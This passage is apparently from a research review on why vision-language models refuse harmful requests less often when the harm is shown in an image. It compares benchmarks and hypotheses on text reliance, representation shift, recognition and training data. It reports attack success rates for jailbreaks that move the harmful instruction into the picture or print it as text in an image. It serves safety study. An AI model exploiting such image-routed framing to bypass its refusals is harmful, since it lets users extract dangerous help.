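If the amount of text safety training doesn't explain which harms lose the most refusal, several other things could. Models may respond less strongly to harm shown in a picture than to harm described in text. A picture may move some requests further from refusal than others. Some harms are hard to recognise in a picture. Developers may also have trained models more on images of certain harms, or set stricter rules for them.

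Of these explanations, only recognition has published figures for each kind of harm. Those figures fit the refusal results fairly well when the harmful content is in the picture, but they can't explain the matching-picture results, because there the text already states the whole request.

### Refusal reacts more to words than to pictures

If refusal depends mainly on wording, it should drop little for harms that are clear from the text. A model would still refuse a request that mentions suicide, whatever picture came with it, but would be more likely to answer a request for the steps of "this activity" next to a photo of a forged cheque, because only the photo shows the harm.

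Li, Zhang and colleagues measured this reliance on words in 10 VLMs. They combined 472 harmful requests with eight image conditions, ranging from no image to the request printed as a poster. The text prompt was the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity in the image. The table shows refusal rates in percent for five of the models.

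| Model | Harmful text, no picture | Harmful text, harmful picture | Neutral text, harmful picture | Neutral text, harmful words in picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 76.9 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.1 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 67.8 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

When the text contained the full request, a harmful picture lowered refusal by less than two points on average across the ten models. Refusal fell most in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In roughly half the cases where that model switched to complying, it referred to the picture first. Qwen3-VL-8B refused at least 97.0% of the requests in every image condition. When the text was neutral, all ten models refused more often if the picture contained the harmful words than if it showed a harmful scene.

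The researchers also looked for the individual units inside each model that drive refusal, and found between 48 and 130 for text but at most nine for images. The text units also mattered more than the image units when only the picture was harmful. However, *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) reports that text and image evidence share a single internal direction when a safety verdict depends on both. The two studies examined refusals and verdicts respectively, so models may combine the evidence when they judge safety but still refuse mainly because of the words.

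The refusal rates are high partly because of how Li, Zhang and colleagues chose the requests. They started with 1,873 and kept the 472 that passed a quality check and that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. Any harm that models refuse less consistently in text would be nearly absent from the final set, and pictures might affect refusal of those harms most. The requests fall into nine categories, but the study doesn't report refusal rates by category.

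Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, are also easier to attack when the harmful instruction is in the image rather than the text. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) gave three of them written safety guidance and then moved the harmful instruction from the text into the image. On 100 requests, the attack success rate rose from 0.0% to 51.5% in LLaVA-CoT, from 2.0% to 21.0% in MiMo-VL-7B-RL and from 25.3% to 39.2% in R1-OneVision.

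*Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) seems to contradict this. Its average ASR is 47.18% when the text states the harm and 32.25% when the image carries it. But the model may have given some of the safe answers only because it missed the harm in the picture. Pictures without words had the lowest ASR, at 21.21%, which fits this explanation.

Reliance on words can't be the whole explanation. In the matching-picture tests, LLaVA-1.5 received every harmful request in full and still lost refusal on all five harms.

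### A picture may move some requests further than others

Liu, Shang and colleagues argue that adding a picture moves the model's internal state away from the region where its language backbone learned to refuse during text training. This could weaken refusal more for some harms than others. If pictures shift all requests equally far, refusal will fail first for the harms whose requests started closest to the edge of that region. Alternatively, pictures may shift requests for some harms further than others.

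To test whether the shift causes the loss, they estimated it and removed it:

**corrected state = state with picture + α × (state with text alone − state with a meaningless picture)**

Here α sets the strength of the correction. On the 1,110 requests with harmless pictures, using one common direction for the whole dataset lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers from 61.53% to 5.41%, and using a separate direction for each request lowered it to 3.15%. The common direction therefore achieved 96% of the reduction that separate directions did, which suggests that pictures move most of these requests in much the same way.

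The common direction worked less well on jailbreak prompts covering a dozen topics, where it lowered the rate from 21.52% to 8.33%. Separate corrections lowered it to 4.55%. The shift may vary more between those prompts, but the results don't show whether it varies by harm or by style of jailbreak.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMAligner*, tested whether the refusal mechanism still works when a picture is present. They found the internal direction that separates harmless text requests from harmful ones that the model refuses, then measured how far a harmless request has to move in that direction before the model refuses it. They called that point the refusal boundary. When they moved harmless requests with pictures to the boundary, four models refused 68% to 92% of them. Moving the requests equally far in an unrelated direction had much less effect.

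So the mechanism still works, but many harmful requests with pictures don't reach the boundary. The table shows the combined results for the eight harm scenarios of *MM-SafetyBench* as percentages.

| Model | Refused, text | Refused, with picture | Past the boundary, text | Past the boundary, with picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6 | 0.6 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 30.4 | 4.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 |
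| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0 | 49.8 | 91.6 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 76.2 | 49.3 | 89.0 | 51.9 |

Two newer closed models also refused less with pictures. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 83.0% to 57.0% and Gemini 3 Flash from 69.0% to 46.9%.

Zhang, Li and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the boundary learned from text remains valid. Only its direction is the same for inputs with pictures, and they had to estimate the boundary separately for those inputs. They also combine all the scenarios. Splitting the last column by scenario would show whether pictures leave fraud further from refusal than hate speech.

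Some evidence suggests that the shift begins when developers first connect the image encoder to the language model. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) found that VLMs whose image vectors lay further from their word vectors gave more unsafe answers. The correlation was 0.71, but it was based on only a handful of models, so it could easily be due to chance.

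Yang, Stice and colleagues' training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained LLaVA-1.5 to keep picture vectors close to word vectors, then tested it on the 750 requests that Li, Guo and colleagues wrote. With matching pictures, ASR fell from 68.3% to 52.0%. Vicuna's ASR on text was 26.1%, so the training removed almost two fifths of the rise. It made no difference on *MM-SafetyBench*'s combined pictures, where ASR stayed at 36.4%. The distance between picture and word vectors therefore seems to matter more when the text states the harm than when the picture contains it. Yang, Stice and colleagues don't report the five harms separately, so it is unclear whether the training also narrowed the difference between financial crime and self-harm.

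The type of answer a user asks for also affects where a request lies. Shayegani and colleagues found that harmful requests to mark something in a picture lay closer to harmless requests than matching requests for an answer in words did. This may explain why the models refused so few of the marking requests, but these positions are averages over three sets of harms.

### Some harms are harder to recognise in a picture

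A photo can plainly show a stabbing or a naked body, but fraud and privacy violations depend more on intent or consent, which a photo rarely shows. If the uneven losses arise because the model recognizes some harms less easily than others, harms like these should lose the most refusal when the harmful content is in the picture. They should lose little more than other harms when the text already states the harm.

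Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*, compared how well VLMs recognize nine kinds of harm in words and in pictures. They collected 1,567 images of 75 unsafe concepts, such as robbery and self-cutting, and asked eight VLMs questions like whether each image was safe to view on social media. For comparison, they named the concept in words and attached a blank image. The table shows how often the models called the content unsafe, as an unweighted average across all eight, and the gap between words and pictures in percentage points.

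| Kind of harm | In words (%) | In a picture (%) | Average gap | Gap, LLaVA-7B | Gap, GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 90 | 25 | 65 | 88 | 47 |
| Hate | 85 | 29 | 56 | 66 | 32 |
| Illegal activity | 90 | 35 | 55 | 78 | 36 |
| Substance abuse | 96 | 42 | 54 | 73 | 42 |
| Harassment | 88 | 38 | 51 | 69 | 23 |
| Self-harm | 93 | 51 | 41 | 54 | 19 |
| Violence | 88 | 49 | 39 | 57 | 5 |
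| Sexual content | 89 | 57 | 33 | 27 | 8 |
| Shocking content | 88 | 55 | 33 | 36 | 15 |

The models did well on every harm when it was presented in words, so nearly all the variation in the gap between words and pictures comes from the pictures. The gap was larger for illegal activity than for self-harm in seven of the eight models, and it was also larger for illegal activity than for violence or sexual content. Both results match the usual order of refusal loss. The self-harm result also agrees with *MCBench*, where models judged unsafe scenes of physical harm more accurately than scenes of social harm.

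The match is only approximate. Privacy and fraud have no class here, and "deception" seems to consist largely of conspiracy theories. The concepts that models missed most often included the Illuminati and the flat Earth theory. Judging whether a picture is suitable for social media also differs from refusing to help someone commit a crime.

LLaVA-7B can identify a robbery in an image but often doesn't classify the image as unsafe, so poor recognition isn't the main problem, at least for this model. When Qu and colleagues asked it to pick the right concept from four options, it was correct on 97% of both the illegal-activity and the self-harm images. Yet it called only 20% of the illegal-activity images unsafe, compared with 43% of the self-harm images. The 97% excludes answers that didn't choose an option, which made up a third of the answers across all models.

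LLaVA-7B recognised 95.0% of the unsafe images when the question mentioned a harmful use of the picture, up from 37.3% when it did not. The gap between its recognition of unsafe content in words and in pictures shrank from 57 points to 5. Visual recognition should therefore matter little in the matching-picture tests. Consistent with this, self-harm also lost the least refusal when the picture was a blank canvas, which gave the model nothing to recognise.

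Models can also miss harms that depend on combining a picture with text. *VLSU* reports that in 34% of the errors models made when judging an image and text together, they had classified each part correctly. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) also describes models that read both parts reliably but fail to combine them. An innocent question about a photographed passport is this kind of case, so the problem may affect privacy more than violence.

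Failure to recognise harm doesn't explain most of the lost refusals on *MM-SafetyBench*. Zhang, Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to examine answers that weren't refusals. Depending on the model, 83% to 98% at least partly addressed the harmful request. For three of the four models, the percentages are consistent with samples of only about 80 to 120 answers, far fewer than the number of requests these models failed to refuse. Of LLaVA-1.5's examined answers, 16% were off topic. If those were mostly answers to requests about harms that are hard to photograph, such as malware, LLaVA-1.5's ASR would understate how much refusal it lost on those harms.

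### Image safety data may cover some harms better

Models might refuse best on the harms that their image safety training covered most thoroughly, regardless of what their text training contained. Image examples can change a model's behaviour a great deal, as preference data did when Lee, Kim and colleagues used it on Tulu 2. Qu and colleagues trained LLaVA-7B with reinforcement learning on safe and unsafe images. Its accuracy rose from 51.0% to 88.4% on unsafe images but fell from 96.2% to 92.2% on safe ones.

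Qu and colleagues suggest that models may miss unsafe pictures because they saw few of them in training. By one estimate they cite, only 3% to 6% of the images in large public collections are unsafe, and providers often filter those out. This scarcity may explain the low scores overall, but probably not the differences between harms. Filters are likely to remove nudity and gore more thoroughly than pictures of someone being bullied online, yet sexual and shocking content had the smallest gaps.

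The datasets made for image safety training differ widely in size and in how many categories of harm they cover. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares several. VLGuard (Zong and colleagues) has about 3,000 examples in four harm categories, BeaverTails-V has about 30,000 in nine, and SPA-VL has about 100,000 in 13. SafeAtlas-VL itself has 1.5 million in 15 categories, though it is meant for training models that detect harm, not assistants that refuse. The comparison doesn't include the number of examples for each harm, so a listed category could still have very few.

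How easily a harm can be depicted can also affect what ends up in a dataset. Wang, Zhu and colleagues began with more than 200 million photographs and added computer-generated images. They used an image-matching model to select pictures similar to one of about 8,480 short written descriptions. This kind of search probably finds pictures of assault more easily than pictures of tax fraud. The harms that are hardest to recognise may therefore also have the fewest or least relevant training images, which would make the two explanations difficult to separate.

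Qwen3-VL's results offer one way to separate the effect of safety training from that of ease of recognition. On *MM-SafetyBench*, the model did best on illegal activity and worst on sexual content, roughly the reverse of what ease of recognition predicts. Targeted safety training, plausibly including image data, could produce that reversal, but this remains a guess without access to Qwen's safety data.

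Teaching a VLM to refuse harmful visual inputs may not always require image data. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained VLMs to refuse instead of giving harmful answers, a procedure known as unlearning. After this training on text alone, LLaVA-1.5 had an ASR of 0.4% on harmful visual inputs. Training on images carried over less well to text, where ASR was 13.9%.

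This conflicts with the experiments by Zong and colleagues and by Lee, Kim and colleagues, in which text training helped much less with pictures. One possible reason is that unlearning also penalises harmful answers directly, whereas ordinary safety tuning only supplies better ones. The protection also weakened when Balaji and colleagues presented the harmful requests as words in a picture, with up to 58% to 69% of the suppressed behaviour returning, depending on the model.

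### Stricter rules for the gravest harms

Developers may be stricter about some harms than others. If so, models from different companies should keep refusing requests about those harms, across different kinds of request. Self-harm and child sexual exploitation are the most likely candidates, because nearly all the model families in *DUAL-Bench* were least likely to describe pictures containing requests about them.

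No cause has been documented for that reluctance. Developers treat harms differently in training, as Meta did with its answer templates, but Meta's published risk categories don't place self-harm above fraud. The results could reflect a strict internal rule, self-harm requests that are easier to recognise, or a larger share of self-harm examples in training.

A rule also affects refusal only through training examples, stricter labels, larger penalties or a separate filter. Severity is therefore partly a reason why training might differ between harms, and an experiment would have to hold the number of examples constant to test severity's separate effect.

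Models may also score well on self-harm because they have an obvious safe response, which is to express concern and suggest a crisis line. Fraud has no equally standard reply. The judge that Li, Zhang and colleagues used counts a referral to safety resources as a refusal, and a judge of harmful answers would count the same reply as safe. Under either measure, a model trained to offer help would appear well protected on self-harm even if it rarely declined outright.

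Even a strict rule against a harm works only if the model recognizes the harm. Qu and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it was acceptable to post self-harm content on social media. It advised against posting when they described the content in words, but approved when they showed it a picture of self-cutting. GPT-4V, an older model, classified self-harm as unsafe 96% of the time in words and 77% of the time in pictures.

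Harmless requests on the same topics could help distinguish strict rules from better recognition. A model that recognises self-harm well should refuse harmful requests but still answer questions about preventing suicide, while a model with a strict rule would probably refuse some of those questions too. The *DUAL-Bench* results give some support to a strict rule, since many models refused even to describe pictures whose text concerned self-harm, though some may have mistaken that text for the user's request.
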